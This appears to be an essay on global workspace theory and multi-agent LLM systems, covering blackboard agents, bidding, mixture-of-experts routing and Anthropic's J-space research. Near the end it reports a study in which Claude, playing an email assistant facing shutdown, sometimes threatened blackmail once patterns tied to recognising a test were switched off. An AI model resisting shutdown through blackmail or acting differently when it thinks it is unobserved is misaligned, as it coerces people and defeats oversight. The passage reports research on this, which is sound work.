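Tait and colleagues applied their six markers to five systems that use ideas from workspace theory. Two are CogniPair and the design by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Of the other three, MindOS gathers results from its specialists in a working memory, forms a plan and sends it back to them. In Sibyl, a jury of debating agents filters proposals before they reach a shared store. MAGUS searches for an answer by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates at each step.

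| System | Shared state | Independent specialists | Coordinated selection | Limited capacity | Controlled persistence | Goals guide selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindOS | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sibyl | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| MAGUS | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| CogniPair | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
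| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

These scores are far higher than those of the commercial assistants, none of which scored above "partial" on selection. The gap is plausible, but some of the top marks are too generous. Tait and colleagues say CogniPair has a bottleneck that admits one module per cycle, but in the interview example, the model that writes the reply reads instructions from four modules. By their own definition, the losing modules should not have comparable influence, yet weights of 0.29 and 0.25 are comparable. "Partial" would be fairer for both selection and capacity.

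The scoring guide reserves "strong" for systems with robust signs of a marker across several kinds of test and disturbance, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design exists only as a description, so nobody can disturb it. Its full marks show that the description contains the right parts, but a working version might lose marks, for instance if its modules inflated their scores.

Tait and colleagues warn of selection bias across the whole group. The designers of all five systems had read the theory and set out to match it, so high scores are expected and are not evidence that developers who simply want a capable agent would end up with a workspace. Detecting failing tools might be one practical use of the design that does not depend on imitating a mind. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) borrows only the pattern of parallel competition and broadcast,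 and uses it to monitor whether tools are working and to decide which requests take priority. Even there, the idea came from Baars, so it is not an independent discovery.

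## Controlled comparisons of assigned and volunteered work

An orchestrator that sends each query to one specialist may overlook another that has the answer. Researchers can measure this risk by comparing two versions of an agent, one in which a controller assigns the work and one in which specialists decide whether to take it.

These experiments measure accuracy and cost, but a difference in accuracy does not show whether a system has a workspace. The speech program HARPY, for example, made fewer errors than Hearsay-II even though it had no separate specialists to compete.

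### Requests that any helper can answer

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, gave agents questions whose answers lay somewhere in a large, loosely organised collection of data files. A language model sorted the files into groups by name, and a separate file agent studied each group in advance. Another helper could search the web. A main agent then had up to ten steps to write a program that computed the answer. When it needed help:

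1. The main agent posted a request on a blackboard without naming a helper.
2. Each helper read the request and decided whether it could contribute.
3. Those that could wrote a reply. A file agent's reply listed the relevant files and explained how to load and process them.
4. The main agent read the replies and used or ignored them.

In the main comparison system, the main agent worked the same way but called helpers by name and gave them tasks. Two simpler systems had no file agents. One retrieved the five files most similar to the question, and the other put all the files into the model's context.

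The questions came from three benchmarks. KramaBench already required agents to find the right files, and Salemi and colleagues adapted DSBench and DA-Code to require it too, by pooling the files from all the questions. The average scores were:

| Model | All files in context | Five retrieved files | Assigned work | Volunteered work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
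| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1% | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Volunteering beat the best alternative by 13% to 57% in relative terms. The 57% comes from the weakest model, where the gain was only about three percentage points. With Claude 4 Opus, assignment still did better on KramaBench's environmental questions (39.2% versus 34.4%) and legal questions (44.1% versus 42.5%).

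A controller needs information about what each helper holds to assign requests well. A file agent has already analyzed its own files, so it can judge their relevance better than the controller can. On one question about patients' ages and a protein measure called the APP-Z score, the volunteering system found the right two files and gave the correct answer, 60. The assigning system used a different protein measure from another file and answered 74. In another case, three of eight helpers replied to a request and together identified every file needed.

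If this explanation is right, volunteering should help more when there are more files. Salemi and colleagues found that the relative gain did tend to grow with the number of files. It was 70% on DA-Code, which has 145 files, and larger on KramaBench's astronomy questions, which have 1,556. They reported an astronomy gain of 211%, but their scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 18.0%, a gain of about 112%.

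On legal and wildfire questions, however, the volunteering system was worse at identifying the files it needed but gave slightly better final answers, so finding the right files cannot be the whole explanation.

The two systems also differ in more than who decides which helper does the work. A posted request reaches every helper, while an assigned one reaches only the helper the main agent names. The assigning system also made its calls one after another, which probably used up more of its ten steps. The volunteering system did better when it had more steps. Volunteering cost about 1.8 times as much per question as assignment and took about as long.

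A useful comparison would be a controller that sends every request to every helper and requires each one to reply. If it did as well as volunteering, the benefit of volunteering would come from broadcasting the request, not from letting helpers decline it.

In both versions, the main agent still runs the task. It decides when to ask for help, what to ask for and which replies to use, and it writes the final program. Helpers cannot read one another's replies, because Salemi and colleagues put these on a separate board that only the main agent sees. The system therefore broadcasts requests but not replies, and the replies do not compete for limited space.

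A helper also cannot raise a matter that nobody has asked about. In the coding agent example, a security scanner might correctly decline a request about failing tests because it had nothing to contribute, and so never report the exposed password.

### A controller that chooses who contributes

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes LbMAS, a system with nearly the opposite design. A language model called the control unit chooses which agents act in each round, based on the question, the blackboard and a description of each agent's abilities. The chosen agents read all the public messages on the blackboard, including other agents' answers.

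Some agents are experts the system creates for the question. Others have permanent roles, such as a planner, a critic that looks for errors, and a cleaner that deletes redundant messages. The process ends when a "decider" agent gives an answer, or after four rounds.

Han and Zhang then removed the control unit and told the agents to decide for themselves whether to respond:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with control unit | Accuracy without | Tokens with control unit | Tokens without |
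|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.17% | 85.52% | 5.1 million | 18.8 million |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 54.04% | 53.53% | 3.0 million | 13.3 million |
| MATH (mathematics) | 72.60% | 72.80% | 4.7 million | 13.9 million |

Assigned and volunteered work differed in accuracy by only one question out of 500 on MATH and four out of 1,140 on MMLU, but volunteering used about three to four and a half times as many tokens.

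Volunteering most likely helped in one system and not the other because of private knowledge. A file agent has studied files that the main agent has not seen. The agents in LbMAS have no such files, and the control unit has a description of what each agent can do, so an agent has little basis for deciding better than the control unit when it should contribute. But the two experiments also used different tasks and models. Repeating the LbMAS comparison after giving each agent private documents would test the explanation directly.

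Han and Zhang also had the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of deleting them, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MMLU, 0.5 on GPQA and 1.6 on MATH. These drops are small, but they are consistent with a benefit from keeping unneeded content out of a shared store.

### Central control and the spread of errors

A larger study varied how agents communicate and whether an orchestrator directs them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

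- **Independent:** agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides up the task, and checks and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate with one another in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. All the designs had the same tools and prompts, and similar computing budgets. The table gives the single agent's score on five of the six benchmarks and each team's relative change from that score.

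| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent, while independent teams did 1.7% better. These results and those for software engineering rest on only 20 tasks for each combination.

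The type of task mattered much more than whether there was an orchestrator. Centralised and decentralised teams scored within about five percentage points of each other on every task in the table, but both scored more than 25 points above the single agent on finance and more than 20 points below it on planning. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings. In the planning task, a single agent made a Minecraft wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about steps that one agent could do alone.

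Agents in the decentralised teams debated in set rounds rather than volunteering for work. Kim and colleagues left out blackboard systems, noting that the classical ones assume structured messages and may not suit agents that write ordinary language. The two blackboard systems above suggest that language models can use a blackboard without structured messages.

An orchestrator seemed to limit the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work that coordination failures caused, taking a single agent as 1. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. They attribute the centralised teams' low figure to the orchestrator cross-checking its subagents' reports before combining them. An orchestrator that rejects a faulty report is choosing among contents as well as deciding which subagents to call.

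Independent teams had an overall failure rate of 63.0%, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they got 17 times as many answers wrong. The larger figures also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency.

They also mixed strong and weak models within centralised teams on the web research task. In all three model families, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. This makes it harder to credit a team's success mainly to its orchestrator's judgement.

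### Bidding for work

An agent that volunteers for a task may also report how strong a candidate it is. An auction can then choose among these bids by a fixed rule, so the agents compete by strength. This works only if the bids reflect competence.

*MarketBench* (2026) gives the lowest payment an agent should accept for a task as

*b*\* = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and the penalty is what it pays if it fails. Suppose the tokens cost $1 and the penalty is $2. An agent with a 70% chance of success needs about $2.29 to break even, and one with a 40% chance needs $5.50. But if the weaker agent believes that its chance is 80%, it will bid $1.75 and win. Choosing the lowest bid can therefore favour overconfidence over competence.

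When *MarketBench* asked models to predict their own success on 93 programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was sharply overconfident, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were underconfident. The models were much worse at predicting how many tokens they would use, and the median estimate was about 2% of the actual number. Showing a model its record on other tasks made its forecasts more useful. Each auction had only one model, bidding against an independently drawn price, so the results concern the quality of bids and not competition between agents.

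*Agora* (2026) used bids to allocate tasks among agents. It measured the bids' reliability by expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The error was 0.222 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.357 for Qwen3-14B, and all six models shown were overconfident. A calibration step then adjusted the bids to match accuracy more closely.

| Benchmark | Strong baseline | Auction with raw bids | Auction with calibrated bids |
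|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Second | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Third | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Fourth | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Fifth | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than the baseline on four of the five benchmarks with raw bids, but better on all five with calibrated bids, though by only 0.2 points on one. In these tests, competition by bid strength helped reliably only after something outside the bidders had corrected their bids. The Conscious Turing Machine gives its processors a learning algorithm to make the same kind of correction.

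Agents can also compete for a turn to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) simulates discussions with assigned turns and discussions in which agents claim a turn after privately evaluating what others have said. An agent may claim a turn because it disagrees or because the moment seems right. Neither reason indicates competence, so a designer who used willingness to speak as a bid would face the calibration problem again.

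### Experts that select themselves

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison inside a single neural network, where they can change the selection rule and keep most of the rest fixed. A gate, or router, sends each token to a few of a model's experts, so it selects computation rather than content. But it has a similar difficulty to an orchestrator that calls tools on demand, because it must predict which expert will do well before that expert has done anything.

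Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, removed the router. Every expert performs a small first step on each token, and the experts with the strongest responses carry on while the others stop. The score of expert *i* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = ‖*x W<sub>i</sub>*‖

where *x* represents the token, *W<sub>i</sub>* is a matrix belonging to the expert, and the bars denote the size of the resulting vector.

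The idea came from an experiment in which Lv and colleagues removed the routers from trained models and chose experts by the size of their responses, without retraining. On MMLU, Mixtral's accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 66.7% with the best measure of response. Phi-3.5-MoE's fell from 78.2% to 38.0%, so a strong response does not always indicate competence.

The next comparison used models of 732 million parameters, trained from scratch, with eight experts per layer and two active at a time. The best version with a router averaged 43.71% across eight tests, while the self-selecting versions averaged between 43.77% and 44.46%, a gain of at most 0.75 percentage points. The gain does not seem to come from using more parameters for selection, because a router of similar size did no better than 43.71%. The best self-selecting version processed tokens about 7% more slowly and used 13% more memory.

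An expert that always responds strongly could win too often, like an overconfident bidder. Lv and colleagues checked for this and found that experts in the same layer responded on similar scales after early training. The language models in the auctions had no shared training of this kind to make their bids comparable.

*CompeteSMoE* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) makes experts compete and trains a router to predict the winners. In a contest, every expert computes its complete output, and those with the largest outputs win. This takes a lot of computation, so each layer holds a contest in only about 5% of training steps. In an improved version, also titled *CompeteSMoE*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that competition needs less data to learn well than standard routing does.

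Pham and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia articles, their method reduced it from 34.1 to 31.3 in one medium-sized network and from 34.7 to 34.2 in another. All the networks were very small, with at most 36 million parameters, and they trained most of them only once. Still, the method shows how a central selector can learn from competition among experts and then replace it, though the selector needs occasional real contests during training because the experts keep changing.

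Self-selection and competition are also separable. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that the experts in Autonomy-of-Experts score themselves, but a central rule still ranks them and admits a fixed number. In their own design, an expert runs whenever its response passes a threshold, however strongly the others respond. They compared the four possible combinations in models of about 93 million parameters:

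| Who scores the experts | Do experts compete for a fixed number of places? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Yes | 31.22 |
| Experts themselves | Yes | 30.00 |
| Router | No | 29.60 |
| Experts themselves | No | 28.73 |

Letting experts score themselves helped, and so did removing the competition between them. The benefit of volunteering is therefore not evidence that competition helps, at least when the system is selecting computation. At about 800 million parameters, the design without a router or competition reduced perplexity from 24.58 to 19.97, but raised average accuracy on nine other tests only from 40.0% to 40.8%.

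Without competition, a system needs another way to keep all its experts from running at once. Liu and colleagues use a training penalty that grows when too many experts are active. Han and Zhang's agents had no comparable penalty when they decided whether to respond, which may be one reason they used so many more tokens.

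## Experiments that intervene inside models

Researchers can test whether the parts of a system use what they receive from one another by changing a message on its way through a model, or changing how the model selects its messages, and watching what the model does next. Comparing the accuracy of two designs does not show this. Researchers have run such experiments on small models built around a workspace and on large models in which a workspace might have formed without being designed.

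### One question with three possible answers

AFGW, which Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu built for *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, is the small language model described earlier, with 6.9 million parameters. Packets from its four modules compete with an empty option for a single broadcast. One module reads records of who holds which object, another reads records of where each person is, and the other two have no records. For each token of an answer, the modules go through four rounds of reading, writing packets and receiving the broadcast.

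A question like "Where is the football?" needs both sets of records. Four trained models answered 2,006 of 2,048 such questions correctly, but only 488 with the broadcast switched off. Accuracy barely changed on questions that needed only one set of records.

So the models depend on the broadcast, but they could be using it in either of two ways. In recombination, as He and Wu call it, the first module sends the name of the person holding the football, and the location reader looks that person up. This is what workspace theory describes. In relay, the message already contains the final answer, and the location reader merely passes it on. Switching off the broadcast would spoil the answer in both cases, so it can't show which one the models use.

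The transplant test by He and Wu separates the two. In one set of facts, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second set, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ran the model on the first set, but replaced one packet from the module that tracks who holds what with the packet that module had produced for the second set.

| Answer | What it would mean | Without transplant | With transplant |
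|---|---|---|---|
| Room | The location reader ignored the new message | 98.0% | 0.7% |
| Kitchen | It passed on an answer worked out elsewhere | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Hospital | It combined "Bill" with its own records | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Anything else | | 0.8% | 1.1% |

"Hospital" is the hybrid answer, which is wrong for both sets of facts. The message works by changing which record the location reader looks up. When He and Wu left the foreign packet in place but restored the reader's original look-up request, the original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

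They also trained a version with three receivers, which held records of people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one packet made all three give their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it. This is close to the theory's idea of a broadcast, since each specialist used different knowledge to interpret the same message.

### Broadcast without competition

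He and Wu then removed the competition by training four matching models in which each module and the empty option always had a weight of 1/5. The modules could not exchange messages at all during an earlier training stage, so these models were never trained with competition.

| Out of 2,048 questions | Learned competition | Fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct answers with the broadcast off | 488 | 495 |
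| Hybrid answers after transplanting one packet | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Hybrid answers after transplanting three packets | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The models did just as well without competition, and their receivers still combined the broadcast with their own records. A single transplanted packet had less effect, as expected, because it makes up only a fifth of the broadcast.

This is the best experimental support so far for the view that a workspace needs only a shared store and a broadcast. He and Wu conclude only that receivers' use of a broadcast does not depend on how the system allocates access to it. Their narrower conclusion seems right to me.

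The modules hardly competed under the learned weights. He and Wu examined the weights in a set of similar models trained on less data. At the step that mattered, the module with the needed fact always won, with an average of 96% to 99.5% of the weight. Changing the facts moved only about 2% to 3% of the weight. The type of question determined which module won, and a packet could not win by containing something important. Fixing the weights therefore replaced one nearly fixed rule with another.

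The other is that the models had very little to exclude. Each packet has a part that carries words, and for the two modules without records this part is always empty. It is also the part that matters, since transplanting it alone produced 1,741 hybrid answers, while transplanting the rest of the packet produced 41. So with equal weights, the only words broadcast alongside the name "Bill" came from the location reader, which already had them.

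A rough calculation suggests when equal mixing would stop working. A packet in AFGW is a list of 640 numbers. Suppose *n* modules write packets of equal size that point in random, unrelated directions. Measured along the direction of the packet a receiver needs, the interference from all the others has a typical size of

√((*n* − 1) / 640)

relative to the packet itself. For four modules this is about 0.07, so the message is easy to pick out. For a thousand modules it is about 1.25, and the interference is stronger than the message. Trained packets are not random, so the real limit could be quite different, but a brain has far more than four specialists.

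Selection also affected accuracy in the models trained on less data, which had learned to rely on it. Moving all of the needed module's weight to the empty option at that one step reduced their correct answers from 333–364 out of 512 to 198–236.

The result suggests that an agent with three tools and short outputs may lose nothing by admitting every output to the workspace, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent with a hundred scanners.

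### Competition that nobody uses

A workspace's competition and broadcast can also make almost no difference. He and Wu trained two models with the same kinds of parts as AFGW, but let one module read all the records and let the output stage read the workspace directly. Both models answered every question correctly. When He and Wu switched off everything the modules receive from the workspace, including a separate signal about the goal, the models still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly. Switching off only the broadcast, or replacing it with the broadcast from a different question, changed no answers, because the module that read all the records had worked them out by itself.

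A list of conditions that checks only for the right parts would classify these models as having a workspace, and the same could happen with an agent. An orchestrator might collect reports from five specialists but answer from what was already in its context, and its logs would look the same as if it had used the reports. A developer could check with the transplant test, giving the orchestrator a specialist's report from a different project and seeing whether it ignores the report, copies its conclusion or combines it with information about the current project.

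Knowing the agent's design would not be enough to predict whether it relays or recombines. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture on different data. One relayed in 511 of 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512.

Removing a part is not always a good test of whether a system uses it. In two models with a second route between the readers, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanting a packet through the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid. The models were using the workspace, even though they rarely needed it to answer correctly. This is a reason for caution about experiments like Cognibit's, which measure a part's importance by removing it.

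The transplant test does not require a model built around a workspace. He and Wu tried it on a small pretrained Qwen model, which had to name an object's owner and then look up that person's locker code. Changing the model's internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

### The J-space in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a workspace in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can usually report what is in their workspace, and searched for internal representations that the model could put into words.

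A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the state of each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state would affect the model's final layer, and averaged this over many texts. The result is a matrix called a Jacobian. Leaving out a scaling step, the method scores each word *w* in the vocabulary as

score(*w*) = *u<sub>w</sub>* · (*J h*)

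where *h* is the state of the layer, *J* is the averaged Jacobian and *u<sub>w</sub>* is the direction in the final layer that makes the model produce the word. A high score means that the model is disposed to say the word at some point, even if it never does. The averaging filters out representations that happen to affect the output in only one context. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

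They then edited it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives these examples:

| Task | Edit to the J-space | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "Spider" to "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Give France's capital, language, continent and currency | "France" to "China" | All four answers change to match China |
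| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | None, and the model carries on in fluent Spanish |

The France example is the most relevant to broadcast. One edit changed four different kinds of answer, so the processes that produce them seem to read the same representation. The model's components are also unusually well connected to the J-space. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to a J-space pattern as do so for an ordinary one.

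The Spanish passage shows that practised skills can bypass the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero.

### How contents get into the J-space

The J-space holds about 25 concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in any layer. That is a lot for a workspace, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of these concepts are different words for parts of one idea. They report a later analysis that found only one or two coherent ideas in each layer and about six altogether, and these ideas changed abruptly when the topic did. By this count, the J-space's capacity is close to Baars's estimate of one to four unrelated items.

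The model's task affects what enters the J-space. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line of text because that helps it predict where the line will end. The count normally stays out of the J-space but enters when a task requires the model to use it explicitly. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space, which looks like top-down attention.

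Contents also enter the J-space without anyone asking for them. "ERROR" appeared there when Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had mentioned, and "injection" and "fake" appeared when it read search results designed to manipulate it. These are the closest examples in a language model to a person's attention being caught by their own name. If a coding agent opened a configuration file to repair a test, an exposed password might enter the J-space in the same way, although Anthropic does not report trying this.

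It is less clear whether contents compete to enter the workspace. Anthropic says it does not know what mechanism determines which contents enter. Dehaene and Naccache write that the work does not establish the competitive, all-or-none entry that their theory predicts. Two analyses added after their first draft point toward this kind of entry. When evidence is ambiguous, the model's early layers represent the ambiguity, but its later layers quickly settle on one interpretation. The model also does somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind.

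Competition would produce both results, but other mechanisms could too. A central comparator would also settle on one interpretation, and two tasks can interfere with each other for reasons unrelated to entry into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing for competition more directly by showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the theory's account applies, early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space representation should switch on suddenly at some threshold. Near that threshold, the same image should sometimes enter the J-space and sometimes not.

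### Whether the J-space is a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and think Claude has many of the ingredients of conscious processing, but they also list large differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once, although the text it has already written can influence what it does next. The J-space also has no neurons of its own, because the same units carry contents outside it.

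Anthropic published their commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who separate three claims that the word "workspace" can run together:

1. Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. Those representations form a single, unified stream.
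3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with specialised modules that all receive the same content.

They think the evidence for the first claim is strong, but want more evidence before accepting the others. The paper does not emphasise separate modules or the broadcast of identical content to each. They also doubt that the J-space matches any real workspace exactly, because the method depends on the model's vocabulary. It can count "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" separately, and it may miss a concept that has no single token.

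If the available representations do not form one stream, there may be no single workspace for contents to compete over. Editing "France" provides evidence for a shared representation of one country, but it does not show that France and an unrelated concept have to compete for the same limited capacity.

Other critics reject the comparison. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* attacks the method the other findings depend on, and calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports that Erik Hoel does not accept that the J-space is a workspace in the theory's sense. Unfalsifiability is a serious charge if the J-space is supposed to reveal experience. It has less force against claims about how the model works, because the experiments behind those claims could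 have failed. If Claude had still answered "8" after the edit from "spider" to "ant", that would have counted against the J-space having any role in the reasoning.

### Choosing among objects in a picture

Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang tested selection more directly in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, using models that take in images as well as text. In these models, a vision encoder processes the image and a language decoder combines the result with the user's question. Huang and Wang adapted Anthropic's method to read concepts from both the encoder and the decoder.

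The researchers chose 100 photographs and three objects in each. For every object, they wrote a question that identified it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. They gave the model the same photograph with each question in turn. At each layer, they ranked the three object names by how readable each was just before the model answered. A layer passed for a photograph only if the right object ranked first for all three questions.

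This is a demanding test. If a layer's ranking didn't depend on the question, the same object would always come first, so the layer would get only one of the three questions right and fail. If the layer ranked the objects at random for each question, it would pass with probability (1/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 4%.

In the early layers of the decoder, almost no photographs passed. The pass rate rose sharply in a band of later layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. It rose much less when they replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, so the rise did not come from the questions alone. They found the same pattern in nine models from three families. The location of the rise is weaker evidence, because they located the workspace partly by the readability of concepts.

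With a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, a question about the left-hand object made "cup" more readable, and in many of these layers "blue" as well, although the question did not ask about colour. In a picture with a dog in front and a cat in the distance, a neutral question favoured the dog because it was more prominent. Changing the goal by asking about the distance favoured the cat and a nearby tree instead.

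In this design, the candidates also exist before the question helps select one of them, a requirement that agents calling tools on demand do not meet. The vision encoder processes the whole picture before the decoder combines it with the question, and Huang and Wang could read several objects and colours from the encoder's states without any question.

The study does not show that the objects compete by suppressing one another, because an object can rank below others even if it is represented just as strongly as before. In one test, "book" was less readable when the model was told to ignore the book than when it was asked for the cup directly, which is better evidence that something can suppress a content. A fuller test, a machine version of the gorilla experiment, would keep the question the same and make an object nobody asked about larger, brighter or more alarming.

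Content that loses the contest may still have an effect. Huang and Wang showed a model a grey image and asked for a country's capital, then inserted the country-related part of its internal state from a run with the country's flag. This recovered the right answer in about 85% of cases. But only about 15% of cases also passed the reverse test, in which removing that part from the flag run spoiled the answer. The model evidently had other ways to get from the flag to the capital. Huang and Wang say they have not identified the mechanism that broadcasts a selected concept.

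They also trained the connection between a vision encoder and a language model, and used a picture of a cup and a book to track how selection developed. Both names became readable early in training, but the model reliably favoured the right name for each question only later. This is a single example, but it fits He and Wu's finding that access and selection can occur separately.

### What an inner workspace would mean for orchestrators

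If the model in charge of an agent has its own workspace, a tool call may be one of that workspace's outputs, as reaching for a cup is for a person. Anything in the context could supply candidates, and some of them would enter the J-space and influence which tool the model called. On this view, selection happens inside the orchestrator before it calls a tool, rather than the orchestrator deciding from outside what enters a workspace.

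The specialists would then be parts of the model instead of its tools. Candidates include the attention heads, which carry information between different places in the text, and the feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each place. Huang and Wang note that Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads relay J-space content and that feed-forward layers amplify J-space patterns far more than random ones. The vision encoder in a model that processes images is a clearer case, because it handles one kind of information before the rest of the model uses it.

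In most models these parts run on every token without being called, so the objection about missing candidates does not apply to them. Models with a gate that chooses among experts are a partial exception. It is less certain that these parts are specialists in Baars's sense. A single attention head may contribute to many unrelated tasks, and nobody has shown that groups of heads form separate modules comparable to vision or memory.

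On this view, a file reader only supplies material for the model's internal specialists to interpret. A subagent is a separate system with its own workspace, and its report is more like a letter from a colleague than a signal from another part of the same brain.

There is some evidence that J-space contents affect what an agent does. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that learns an executive is planning to shut it down and having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. When the researchers turned off the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

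That experiment did not examine how the model chooses tools. A researcher could test this by replacing "tests" with "security" in the J-space just before a coding agent's next call, and checking whether the agent runs the scanner instead of the test runner. I expect the result to depend on how routine the choice is. Running the tests after an edit is routine for a coding agent, and could bypass the J-space as producing fluent Spanish does. Choosing a tool for an unfamiliar fault seems more likely to depend on the J-space. Norman and Shallice similarly distinguished routine actions from those that need supervision.

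The selector may also lie partly outside the workspace. Huang and Wang describe an experiment by Kawada and Kellis (2026), who compared runs in which a model accepted an answer supplied to it with runs in which it did not. Swapping the J-space part of the model's state between the two kinds of run did not change how often the model accepted the answer, while swapping the rest made it accept the answer less often. Whatever made the model accept the answer was therefore mostly outside the J-space. This is compatible with Baars's theatre, where the director works backstage, but it means that reading the J-space may not show why a particular content entered it.

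An inner workspace would begin to break the orchestrator's judgement down into simpler parts, as an answer to the homunculus objection must. It would not give the agent access to information that never reaches the context. If no tool has opened the file containing a password, no attention head can respond to the password, and the agent would still act as a supervisory system when it uses its tools.
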